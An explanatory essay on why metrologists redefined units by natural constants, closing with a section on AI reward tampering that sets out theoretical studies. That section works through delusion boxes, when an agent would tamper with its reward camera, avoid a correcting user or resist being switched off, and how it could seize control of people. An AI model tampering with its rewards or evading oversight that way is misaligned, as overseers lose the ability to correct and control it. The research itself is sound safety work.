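Crease (2018) recounts that in the 1950s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach considered what would follow if an earthquake destroyed the vault near Paris and disfigured the standards inside. He judged the answer "logically very complicated". Britain had already faced a similar problem. In October 1834 fire destroyed the Houses of Parliament and ruined the brass bar that legally defined the yard, melting out one of the gold studs that marked its length. The law provided for restoring a lost yard with a pendulum, but the commission that took up the problem in 1838 recommended using other bars that had been accurately compared with the lost one. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, reported on the work to the Royal Society in 1857 in *Account of the Construction of the New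 National Standard of Length*.

The restoration worked because several such bars had survived and nobody had shortened them. If the only surviving bar had belonged to a cloth merchant, the merchant could have filed it down to sell less cloth per yard. The new yard might then have been too short, and comparing it with the merchant's bar would not have revealed the error.

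## Why metrologists replaced objects with constants of nature

Metrologists replaced the objects that defined the metre and the kilogram because objects change on their own, and because better instruments showed how imprecisely these objects defined their units. As far as anyone knows, nobody ever deliberately altered them. The definition of the metre changed from a bar to a wavelength of light in 1960, that of the second from the Earth's motion to the caesium atom in 1967, and that of the kilogram from a metal cylinder to the Planck constant in 2019.

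### From the Earth to a bar, and then to light

The metre was first based on a natural reference. In 1791 the French Academy of Sciences proposed dividing the distance between the equator and the North Pole into ten million parts and taking one part as the unit. The astronomers Delambre and Méchain spent most of the decade surveying the arc from Dunkirk to Barcelona. The platinum bar made from their result in 1799 was about 0.2 millimetres too short, mainly because the calculation used a wrong value for the flattening of the Earth.

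Under the original definition, every more accurate survey of the Earth would have changed the metre. So when an international commission planned new prototypes in 1872, it decided to copy the old bar as it was, without reference to the Earth. The bar of 1889, made of platinum with 10% iridium, defined the metre as the distance between two engraved lines at the temperature of melting ice. The lines were slightly ragged under a microscope, so nobody could locate them to better than about a tenth of a micrometre.

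Light offered a finer scale. In 1892 and 1893 Albert Michelson, working at BIPM, found that the metre was about 1.55 million wavelengths of a red light from cadmium. In 1960 the General Conference redefined the metre as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange light from krypton-86. Metrologists chose a number with two decimals so that the new metre would match the bar.

The krypton definition lasted 23 years. A krypton lamp emits a slight spread of wavelengths, which left the metre uncertain by about four parts in a billion, and lasers soon did better. In 1972 physicists at the US National Bureau of Standards measured both the frequency and the wavelength of one laser and multiplied them to get the speed of light. Nearly all the uncertainty in their result came from the krypton metre. The 1983 conference removed that source of uncertainty by fixing the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458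 metres per second, so that a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Because the speed of light is now fixed by definition, the same experiment no longer measures it and instead calibrates a length.

### A second that nobody could observe again

The second was defined by an object, the Earth, as 1/86,400 of an average solar day. But the tides slow the Earth's rotation, which lengthens the day by roughly two milliseconds a century, and the rotation also speeds up and slows down irregularly. In 1956 metrologists used the Earth's orbit to redefine the second as 1/31,556,925.9747 of the year 1900.

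This definition specifies a date, like the definitions that Kripke and Law recommend, but nobody can observe the year 1900 again. To find out how long a second was, astronomers had to record the position of the Moon for years and compare it with tables.

Louis Essen and Jack Parry built a reliable caesium clock at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1955. With astronomers at the US Naval Observatory, they compared it with the Moon's motion for three years and got 9,192,631,770 periods to the second, give or take 20. The 1967 conference adopted the number as exact. In April 2026, at a conference session on redefining the second, Gaëtano Mileti presented his research on how that decision came about. By his account, evidence that atomic clocks were mature enough was vital, but the outcome also depended on negotiations between institutions and on strategic concerns.

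### Seven cylinders and six differences

The kilogram was first defined as the mass of a litre of cold water, then redefined in 1799 as the mass of a platinum cylinder. In 1889 the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder 39 millimetres high and wide, replaced it. BIPM kept the prototype in a vault with six official copies, and dozens more copies went to national laboratories.

Metrologists compared the prototype with its copies in the 1940s and again around 1990. By the second comparison, the copies had gained about 50 micrograms on average relative to the prototype in a hundred years. This is roughly the mass of a fingerprint, or five parts in a hundred million. (The agent that filed 1 per cent off the prototype in the last section removed 200,000 times as much.)

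Officially the copies had become heavier, since the prototype was one kilogram by definition. Physically, the prototype might have lost 50 micrograms, the copies might have gained them, or both might have changed. Weighing can't distinguish between these explanations because a balance measures only the difference between masses. Comparing seven cylinders in every possible pairing yields six independent differences, one too few to determine seven masses.

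The fact that most of the copies disagree with the prototype doesn't show that the prototype changed. It spent more time untouched than some of them, and metrologists clean cylinders before weighing them, which removes dirt and perhaps a little metal. They considered several causes, including mercury vapour and gas escaping from the alloy, without settling on one. Later measurements can't resolve the matter either, because that would require a comparison between the prototype and a constant of nature made in 1889, or at least in 1990. Even in 1990, the best measurements of the Planck constant had uncertainties equivalent to 100 micrograms or more.

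The metre bar was easier to check because metrologists could compare it with light as well as with other bars. It shrank by half a micrometre, which is five parts in ten million, or ten times the relative drift of the kilogram.

BIPM could find and correct drift in the standards below the prototype because only the prototype defined the kilogram. When BIPM took the prototype out in 2014 to prepare for the new definition, the masses of the official copies had barely changed since 1990. But the working standards, the cylinders BIPM used for everyday calibrations, had put its mass scale off by about 35 micrograms, probably through wear.

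### The reasons on record

Drift is the best-known reason for the change, but it mattered most for the kilogram. In its resolutions of 1960, 1967 and 1983, the General Conference mainly complained that the old definitions were no longer accurate enough. The krypton lamp, for example, was replaced because lasers were more accurate, not because it drifted.

The General Conference on Weights and Measures cited doubts about the prototype's long-term stability as a leading reason for redefining the kilogram. In 2011 it listed among the prototype's most significant limitations that its mass was not linked to an invariant of nature, so nobody could be sure it was stable. In 2014 it singled out long-term stability among the benefits of giving up the prototype.

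Wear made this worse, because every use of a standard involves touching it. To protect the prototype, BIPM used it in only a handful of campaigns after 1889, which left most of the world's masses dependent on copies of copies. BIPM still groups its 12 working standards by how often it handles them, according to *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026). It uses three of them once every five years, three once a year, and six throughout the year for its customers. Comparing the frequently used standards with the rarely used ones shows whether the former have worn down and by how much.

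An object can also be lost, as the British yard was in 1834. The 1960 conference wanted a standard that was "natural and indestructible", and krypton-86 atoms are interchangeable.

The old definition also limited access. A country that wanted the most accurate possible kilogram had to send a cylinder to Paris for calibration, and the cylinder's mass could change on the way back. Under a definition based on a constant, any laboratory that can build the experiment can make its own kilogram. In practice only about ten have done so, and the rest still send their cylinders elsewhere for calibration.

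An object also comes in only one size. To calibrate a milligram weight, a laboratory has to divide the kilogram by ten six times over, balancing smaller and smaller weights against each other, and the relative uncertainty grows along the way. The metre bar was just as awkward at the other end of the scale. With a fixed speed of light, astronomers can measure the distance to the Moon by timing a laser pulse, which returns after about 2.56 seconds:

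distance = 299,792,458 × 2.56 ÷ 2 ≈ 384 million metres

The last reason was that electrical laboratories were in effect using their own volt and ohm alongside the official ones. Until 2019 the ampere was defined by the force between two wires. Force depends on mass, so the official volt and ohm also depended on the cylinder. But since 1990 laboratories had relied on two quantum effects, described below, and agreed values for the constants involved. These effects gave far more repeatable voltages and resistances than anyone could derive from the kilogram. Fixing the Planck constant and the charge of the electron brought the two systems together.

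### Nobody was guarding against a cheat

None of the resolutions of 1960, 1967, 1983, 2011 and 2018 lists deliberate alteration among the reasons for a new definition. Metrologists did guard the prototype kilogram. The regulations attached to the Metre Convention of 1875 reserved access to the International Committee, the body that supervises BIPM, and opening the vault took three keys held by different people. These rules protect against theft and forgery as well as carelessness. But an official with a key had very little to gain from altering the prototype, because a change of 50 micrograms in the kilogram would alter the stated mass of a tonne of gold by 50 milligrams.

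Landlords could manipulate the local measures that the metric system replaced. In *Measures and Men*, the historian Witold Kula describes how landlords across Europe measured grain rents with bushels they kept themselves. A lord could have a larger bushel made. He could also heap the grain above the rim when collecting and level it off when selling, or have it poured from a height so that it packed more tightly. A peasant then handed over more grain, though his rent was still ten bushels a year. In 1789, many French parishes asked in their lists of grievances for a single measure for the whole country.

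The reformers of the 1790s were therefore concerned about both cheating and the suspicion of it. When Condorcet presented the Academy's plan in 1791, he said the Academy had tried to exclude anything that might look like a French interest. That was a reason to base the unit on the Earth rather than on a French king's foot. But basing it on the Earth did not stop anyone from demanding a heaped bushel. The state needed public copies of the measures, rules for filling them, and inspectors to prevent that. By the time the General Conference adopted definitions based on krypton and caesium, the people who kept the standards no longer collected the rent.

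### How anyone knows that the constants hold still

Replacing the cylinder with a constant would achieve nothing if the constant drifted too. Asking whether the speed of light or the Planck constant, taken on its own, has drifted raises the same problem as asking whether the metre bar has changed length. The metre is defined as the distance light travels in a set time, so if light slowed down, the metre would shrink too, and the speed of light would still be 299,792,458 metres per second.

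Physicists therefore look for changes in constants that have no units. The most important is the *fine-structure constant*, α, which is about 1/137 and sets the strength of the electric forces inside atoms. It combines the speed of light, the Planck constant and the charge of the electron in a way that cancels the units, so its value does not depend on how the metre or kilogram is defined.

Atomic clocks are a sensitive test of whether α changes, because the frequencies of different atomic transitions depend on α to different degrees. If α rose by one part in 10¹⁷, the ratio between the frequencies of two transitions in a ytterbium ion would change by about seven parts in 10¹⁷. Physicists at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, tracked this ratio for several years and reported in 2021 that α changes by 1.0 ± 1.1 parts in 10¹⁸ per year, which is consistent with no change. The kilogram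 prototype and its copies drifted apart by an average of five parts in 10¹⁰ per year, hundreds of millions of times more than this limit.

Older evidence covers longer periods but is less precise. At Oklo in Gabon, a uranium deposit ran as a natural nuclear reactor about two billion years ago, and its isotopes indicate that α was then within about a ten-millionth of its present value. Around the year 2000, astronomers found signs in the light of distant quasars that α had once been smaller by several parts in a million. Later observations have mostly failed to confirm this. Even if the astronomers were right, a change of that size over ten billion years would be far too slow for any kilogram experiment to detect.

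These tests don't rule out a change in the constants, but they show why such a change would be easier to discover than a change in the prototype. Laboratories everywhere can compare different kinds of atoms, which a change in the constants would affect differently, whereas seven cylinders of the same alloy in the same vault may all change in the same way.

### Weighing with electricity

Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by fixing the Planck constant h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A joule is a kilogram times a square metre per square second, and the metre and the second have their own definitions, so fixing h leaves only one possible size for the kilogram. The definition has no uncertainty, but obtaining a known mass from it requires a physical procedure, called a realisation. The old cylinder was both the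 definition and its realisation, so its mass was always exactly one kilogram.

Most laboratories use a *Kibble balance*, which Bryan Kibble proposed in Britain in 1975. A weight of mass m hangs from a balance together with a coil of wire in a magnetic field. In the first step, the operators send a current I through the coil and adjust it until the magnetic force holds the weight up:

mg = BLI

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, B is the strength of the magnetic field and L is the length of the wire. The trouble is that nobody can measure B and L well enough. In the second step, the operators therefore remove the weight and move the same coil through the same field at a speed v. This generates a voltage:

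U = BLv

The second equation gives BL = U/v. Putting this into the first gives mg = UI/v, and so

m = UI/(gv)

The magnetic field B and the wire length L cancel out. Suppose BL is 700 tesla metres and the mass is one kilogram. Supporting it takes a current I of about 14 milliamperes, and moving the coil at one millimetre per second generates a voltage U of 0.7 volts. The product UI is 9.8 milliwatts, which is also the power needed to lift a kilogram at one millimetre per second.

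The Planck constant comes in through the measurement of U and I. A *Josephson junction* is a thin barrier between two superconductors. When a chip with n such junctions receives microwaves of frequency f, it produces a voltage of exactly nfh/(2e), where e is the charge of the electron. The *quantum Hall effect* occurs in a thin layer of electrons that is very cold and in a strong magnetic field, and gives a resistance of h/(ie²), where i is a small whole number. To measure the current, the operators pass it through a resistor R that they have calibrated against the quantum Hall effect, and compare the resulting voltage with that of a second set of junctions. The product of voltage and current is then

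UI = (n₁f₁h/2e) × (n₂f₂h/2e) × (ie²/h) = (i n₁n₂/4) × h f₁f₂

Two factors of h in the voltages and one in the resistance leave a single h, while e cancels. The mass is therefore

m = (i n₁n₂/4) × h f₁f₂/(gv)

Everything on the right side of the equation except h is a count, a frequency, or a quantity built from lengths and times. Before 2019, laboratories put a known mass into the equation to measure h, whereas now they put in h to measure the mass.

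The derivation assumes that the coil moves exactly vertically, that the magnetic field is the same in both steps and that g is known where the weight hangs. In practice, most of the work goes into satisfying these assumptions. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Turkish laboratory UME added three motors to tilt and shift its magnet, which reduced its misalignment uncertainty from 40 to 22 parts per billion. Canada's NRC had to infer the value of its resistor from how similar resistors had behaved over the years, because its quantum Hall apparatus was broken during the 2024 measurements.

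### Counting atoms

The other method starts from a nearly perfect sphere of silicon, about 94 millimetres across, and works out its mass by finding out how many atoms it contains. Silicon atoms form a regular crystal built from cubes, and each cube accounts for eight atoms. If V is the volume of the sphere and a is the side of a cube, the number of atoms is

N = 8V/a³

A one-kilogram silicon sphere contains about 2.15 × 10²⁵ atoms. Laboratories measure the sphere's diameter in many directions with laser light to get its volume V, and measure the crystal's lattice parameter a with X-rays, which is why metrologists call this the X-ray crystal density method. They use silicon that is almost entirely the isotope silicon-28 so that the atoms have nearly the same mass.

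The mass of one atom comes from the Planck constant by way of the electron. Atomic physics gives the mass of the electron as

mₑ = 2hR/(cα²)

where c is the speed of light and R is the Rydberg constant, which physicists know very precisely from the light that hydrogen emits. Physicists have also measured how many times heavier a silicon-28 atom is than an electron. Multiplying mₑ by this ratio and by N gives the mass of the crystal. The laboratory then corrects for missing atoms and adds the thin layer of oxide and water on the surface.

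While preparing for the 2024 comparison, PTB discovered that the software used to analyse its X-ray measurements had been underestimating the oxygen in the surface layer on its spheres. Correcting the error raised the calculated mass of the layer by 14 micrograms, or 18 per cent. PTB's results in two earlier international comparisons contained much the same error. The problem was in the analysis, not in the definition or the spheres.

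The two methods share very little equipment or physics, so their agreement is good evidence that neither has a large hidden error. The silicon laboratories are less independent of one another. CMS/ITRI in Chinese Taipei measured only the surface of its sphere and used PTB's values for the core volume, crystal spacing and composition.

### Ten laboratories compare their kilograms

For the third such comparison since the redefinition, ten laboratories each determined the masses of one or two standards in their own experiments, then sent the standards to BIPM. Stock and colleagues weighed them there against each other and against BIPM's working standards, whose values are traceable to the old prototype.

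Most of the weighing took place in a vacuum, and metal gains mass in air because water and gases stick to its surface. To measure this gain, BIPM uses two objects of the same alloy and nearly the same mass, a cylinder and a stack of eight discs with 3.6 times the cylinder's surface area. The surface areas have to differ because two identical cylinders would gain the same amount and show no difference. When the pair returned from vacuum to air, the stack gained 12.1 micrograms more than the cylinder. If the gain is proportional to surface area and the cylinder gained x, then 3.6x − x = 12.1, and x is about 4.7 micrograms. A new comparison with the working standards confirmed the resulting mass to within a microgram.

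The table gives the results as Stock and Davidson list them. Each difference is the laboratory's value for a one-kilogram standard minus its value on the old prototype's scale. The standard uncertainty is roughly the size of error the laboratory considers normal.

| Laboratory | Method | Difference (µg) | Standard uncertainty (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM | Kibble balance | −17.8 | 36.1 |
| CMS/ITRI (Chinese Taipei) | Silicon sphere | +4.0 | 37.1 |
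| LNE (France) | Kibble balance | −0.8 | 36.8 |
| METAS (Switzerland) | Kibble balance | −51.1 | 54.1 |
| NIM (China) | Joule balance, a variant of the Kibble balance | −32.2 | 29.3 |
| NIST (United States) | Kibble balance | −15.0 | 13.5 |
| NMIJ (Japan) | Silicon sphere | −21.5 | 21.0 |
| NRC (Canada) | Kibble balance | +9.5 | 11.8 |
| PTB (Germany) | Silicon sphere | −18.5 | 13.7 |
| UME (Türkiye) | Kibble balance | −35.9 | 36.7 |

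The weighted average is −10.7 micrograms, with an uncertainty of 6.4 micrograms. It excludes CMS/ITRI because that institute doesn't belong to a member state. Nine of the ten results lie within one standard uncertainty of the average, and NRC's is 1.7 standard uncertainties away. This is good agreement, though the organisers had discarded one of the two Chinese weights, for which NIM's value was 163 micrograms above BIPM's.

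Results from NRC and PTB, two of the three laboratories with the smallest uncertainties, differed by 50 micrograms in 2021, or 2.8 times their combined uncertainty if their errors were independent. In 2024 the difference was 28 micrograms, or about 1.5 times the combined uncertainty. PTB's correction for the surface layer accounts for 15 micrograms of the reduction.

Disagreements of this kind are why the world doesn't yet take its kilograms straight from the definition. When metrologists fixed the value of h in 2017, they had eight good measurements, some of which differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. If every laboratory had then issued weights from its own experiment, a Canadian kilogram and a German one would have differed by more than was likely given either laboratory's stated uncertainty. The consultative committee for mass therefore asked all the laboratories to use a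 common *consensus value* until the scatter of their results matched their stated uncertainties. The committee has not yet declared that it does.

The consensus value is based on the average of the last three comparisons. Their reference values were −18.8, −15.2 and −10.7 micrograms, which average −14.9. The previous consensus, from 2023, was −7. The committee's rules say it may limit each change to 5 micrograms to keep the unit stable as experiments improve, so it settled on −12. Since 1 March 2026, the old prototype has counted as 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. An agent holding 1,000 kilograms of gold by the 2019 scale would have seen its measured holding fall by 12 milligrams, even though the gold itself had not changed.

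Stock and Davidson express the consensus as an offset from the mass scale that BIPM maintains on its platinum-iridium cylinders. The cylinders also link the three comparisons, which took place years apart, and add an uncertainty of about 5 micrograms. Metal objects are thus still used to maintain the kilogram over time and transfer it between countries, and most weights in the world are traceable to the Planck constant through them. If they drifted, the next comparison with the Kibble balances and spheres could reveal it, which was impossible when the prototype defined the kilogram.

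### Keeping the old size

At each redefinition, metrologists chose the new number so that the unit would stay the same size as far as anyone could measure. For the kilogram, they first measured the Planck constant, h, as well as they could in terms of the prototype, with an uncertainty of one part in a hundred million. They then declared the result exact. This moved the uncertainty to the prototype, whose mass was exactly one kilogram by definition on 19 May 2019 and one kilogram give or take 10 micrograms the next day.

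Metrologists matched each new definition to the old unit, so nobody had to replace a ruler or a set of weights. This also carried old errors into the present units. The metre is still about 0.02 per cent shorter than the Academy planned, because each definition since 1799 has preserved the original error.

The 2019 change went smoothly except in electrical laboratories. The values they had agreed on in 1990 were slightly off, so joining the official system shifted their volt by about one part in ten million. Only the most precise laboratories needed to adjust.

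The second had a different kind of mismatch, with the Earth's rotation. The number chosen in 1967 to define it reproduced a length that ultimately went back to astronomical observations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when days were shorter. Days now average slightly more than 86,400 of these seconds, so timekeepers have inserted 27 leap seconds since 1972 to keep clocks in step with the Earth. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference, meeting in Versailles, voted to stop adding them. World time will run without leap seconds from 20 May 2027, and clocks may drift up to an hour from the Earth's rotation, according to *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (罗, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The vote changes how people number seconds but doesn't affect the length of a second.

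The same conference discussed a new definition of the second, according to 罗, but had none to adopt. BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the Redefinition of the Second* describes the draft resolution prepared for the meeting as one for continued work towards a proposal in 2030. Caesium therefore still defines the second. In 2022 the conference had encouraged its committee to propose by 2026 which atom, or group of atoms, should replace caesium.

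Newer clocks use visible light, which oscillates tens of thousands of times faster than the microwaves of caesium and so divides time more finely. Metrologists could redefine the second using one of the atoms in these clocks, or using a weighted average of several. An average would depend less on the choice of any single atom, but it would be harder to explain and would need new weights from time to time. Metrologists could also fix the value of another constant, such as the mass of the electron, and define the second from it, as they did for the metre and the kilogram. But no one knows any suitable constant accurately enough, so the second would become less precise than it is today.

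*Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second* (Dimarcq et al., 2024) describes what laboratories must achieve before the second is redefined. They aim to realise the new second to about one part in 10¹⁸. Raising a clock by one centimetre makes it run faster by about that much, so laboratories need to know the Earth's gravitational field at each clock very well. They also have to show that distant clocks agree. If they succeed, metrologists will measure the new frequency against caesium as precisely as caesium allows, to about one part in 10¹⁶, and declare that number exact.

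## Why an agent might prefer the reading to the world

An AI agent that earns reward from a reading may gain a great deal by altering that reading, whereas an official with a key to the kilogram's vault had almost nothing to gain by altering the cylinder. Several theoretical arguments about when such an agent would tamper rest on different assumptions about how it chooses its actions.

### The delusion box

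*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent that can place a device, called a *delusion box*, between the world and its sensors. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and writes a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The domes that Armstrong's weather AI builds around its barometers do something similar for one kind of sensor, but the delusion box covers every sensor and can show the agent anything.

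Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards those that conflict with its observations. They compare four agents of this type, which differ in what they value and how far ahead they look.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box is real. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), because even without a box the agent can't earn more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

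p > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent earns 0.5 per step from honest work, it uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If it earns 0.9, it may wait until it is 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain from the box.

The *goal-seeking agent* wants to reach a goal once, as early as possible, and judges from its observations whether it has done so. Each step of delay halves the value, so a goal that takes five steps to reach in the world is worth 1/32. If the box can produce the right observation in one step, using it is worth p/2, where p is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The agent therefore prefers the box whenever p is greater than 1/16. The *prediction-seeking agent* earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It also uses the box, because a program that always outputs the same thing is easier to predict than the world.

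The *knowledge-seeking agent* acts to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It has little reason to use the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designer would expect.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete proofs and that the knowledge-seeking agent has very specialised aims. It would not be much help to someone who wanted a faster program. One condition for its immunity, given in Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is that the box cannot generate random observations. Otherwise, an agent that seeks whatever it can't predict might prefer a source of pure noise to the world.

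An agent that deludes itself is not necessarily harmless. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they blind themselves. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite only the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it still knows what is happening around it. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can overwrite the agent's own program. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program unchanged, because the box provides the maximum reward for as long as the agent keeps running.

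### A box that shows how good the world is

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned about the delusion box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent could discover an equivalent through ordinary learning, even if its designers had a perfect measure of what they wanted. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

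In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program turns the image into a number, and the agent receives this number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number and so improve the world.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed so far. One is that its reward equals the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal* model because the box is far from the agent's computation. The other, the *proximal* model, is that its reward equals the number the camera reads. The two numbers have been the same as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

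The first premise of the argument is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess early in each game what earns points, test the guess and act on it. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives this premise some support by proving that any agent able to generalise to goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But the theorem concerns the environment's behaviour, which an agent could predict well without representing the camera that produces its reward.

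The second premise is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. Suppose it has N steps left and expects 0.6 per step from honest work. A test takes one step and earns nothing. The agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera and sees which number it receives. If the proximal model is right, it can then show the camera a 1 for the remaining steps. If the distal model is right, it goes back to work. Let q be the probability that it gives to the proximal model:

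value of testing = q(N − 1) + (1 − q) × 0.6(N − 1)

value of not testing = 0.6N

With 100 steps left and q at 0.5, testing is worth 79.2 and not testing is worth 60. Testing is better whenever q is above 1.5/(N − 1), or about 1.5 per cent when N is 100. Anybody who knows the wiring can predict that the program will read the paper and the distal model will fail. An agent that wants reward then has a reason to control the camera.

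A designer could build an agent for which this premise is false. Cohen has worked on a *pessimistic* agent, which judges each course of action by its worst result among the models the agent finds reasonably plausible. Such an agent would not run the test, because testing yields 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 under the distal model, less than the 60 it gets from honest work under either model. However, a very pessimistic agent also avoids new actions that would have helped. Cohen doesn't expect normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce a pessimistic agent unless somebody sets out to make one.

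### When the agent doesn't run the test

The third premise is that the agent doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen accepts that the premise fails for an agent that only plays chess. The distal model, "reward comes from winning", is simple, while the proximal model involves a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and people who might interfere with the computer. An agent whose only actions are chess moves would also have trouble testing the proximal model.

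AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. If the proximal model takes 30 more bits than the distal one, q is about one in a billion, and the test above is worth running only if the agent has more than about 1.6 billion steps left. With only ten more bits, about 1,500 steps are enough. These bit counts are only illustrative, but they help explain Cohen's reply. An agent that does useful work in the real world already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and networks, so the proximal model adds little to what it has to represent.

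An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested teaching the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen answered that the mark has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps by someone pressing a button. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which still fits all the data and is only slightly more complicated. Cohen said that enough measures like this might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and that he would like researchers to find out.

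The fourth premise is that testing sacrifices little reward. This depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With five steps left in the example, testing is worthwhile only if q is above 37.5 per cent, and with two steps left it is never worthwhile. A *myopic* agent, which maximises only its next few rewards, may therefore leave the camera alone. Cohen thinks the premise is very likely to hold for agents that look further ahead, because a capable agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

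But a myopic agent's planning limit has to be measured too. Suppose an agent cares only about the reward it receives before a timer goes off. If it can break the timer, that period never ends. Cohen warns that designers should ask how long an agent would take to break the timer, and how long it would take to do serious damage elsewhere.

### If somebody notices

So far the calculation has left out the people who run the agent. They want a better world and would object to a piece of paper taped over the camera. Suppose the test has used one of the 100 steps, and that people who catch the agent tampering switch it off after ten more. The agent then collects 10, whereas honest work for the remaining 99 steps would bring 59.4 and undisturbed tampering would bring 99. If s is its chance of staying on, it gains by tampering when

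99s + 10(1 − s) > 59.4

which requires s to be above about 56 per cent.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's last two premises concern this chance. One is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably find some way to gain control over the people who might stop it. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents at any winnable game. If both hold, the agent will cover the camera and keep using resources to protect its reward, including some that people would rather use to grow food, because each improvement in security slightly raises the reward it expects. Cohen mentions a defence against comets, which might raise the chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent.

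The interviewers objected that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. They also asked whether several agents of similar ability might keep one another in check. Cohen thinks two such agents would be more likely to cooperate to secure both their rewards, since they need mostly the same protection. This reply assumes that both agents want to control their rewards, so it is only as strong as the earlier premises.

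These premises matter much less if the agent only wants to falsify a timer. Cohen doubts that a moderately capable agent would do much harm in pursuit of long-term reward, because people would shut it down. But if an automated test lasts only a few hours, people might not check it until it ends. The agent is almost certain to stay on until then, and it can edit a file without having to defeat anyone.

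### Rocks, diamonds and arrows

A *causal influence diagram* helps identify which parts of a system an agent could gain by changing. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the quantities the agent tries to maximise, and circles represent everything else. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision. Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to study reward tampering.

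The agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so increases its reward. On the diagram, this requires a path of arrows that starts at one of the agent's decisions, passes through that thing and ends at a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no instrumental reason to interfere. It may have no reason even when there is a path, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every situation, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

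In the grid of rocks and diamonds, two weights determine the reward:

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

Each weight is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a weight by stepping on a particular square. The program starts with the wrong weights, −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and keeps them until the agent walks past the user. Two of the paths in the diagram are

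action → objects in the goal area → reward

action → weights → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the first path. Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. With the original weights, the agent can get a reward of 2 by moving the rocks into the goal area. If it visits the user, it can get at most 1, for the diamond. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive will instead avoid the user, flip the diamond weight so that both weights are +1, and bring in all three objects for a reward of 3.

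### Judging the future by today's reward function

One remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, even if that function later changes. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimisation* (RF for reward function) and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on machines that can rewrite their own code. In the grid, the agent would score its plan to flip the diamond weight by the original weights. The two rocks count for +2 and the diamond for −1, for a total of 1. Leaving the weights alone and collecting only the rocks scores 2, so the agent no longer gains by flipping any weight.

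In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a chess program that receives its moves as typed text. A bug lets the program's agent type a command that replaces its goal with one that any outcome satisfies perfectly. An agent that judges the future by the goal it will have then should type the command and make sure that nobody reverses it. An agent that judges the future by its present goal has no reason to type the command, because doing so doesn't win any games. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function, which assigns values to outcomes.

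"Harmless" here means that the agent won't replace its goal with a worse one. If the goal was wrong to begin with, an agent in the grid that foresees the correction will avoid the user, because a diamond and no rocks is worth −1 by its present weights. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its goal will never change, although its later actions will follow any new weights. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. In their grid it walks past the user, gets the correct weights and collects the diamond. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage, so the designer has to decide which risk is greater.

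Both versions also assume, among other things, that only the agent uses its reward function. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

None of this protects the function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. With one real diamond, the agent can reach a count of 1 honestly, or up to 4 by adding four fakes. The reward function hasn't changed, and it gives the future with four fakes a higher score, so an agent that judges futures by its present function still gains by adding them.

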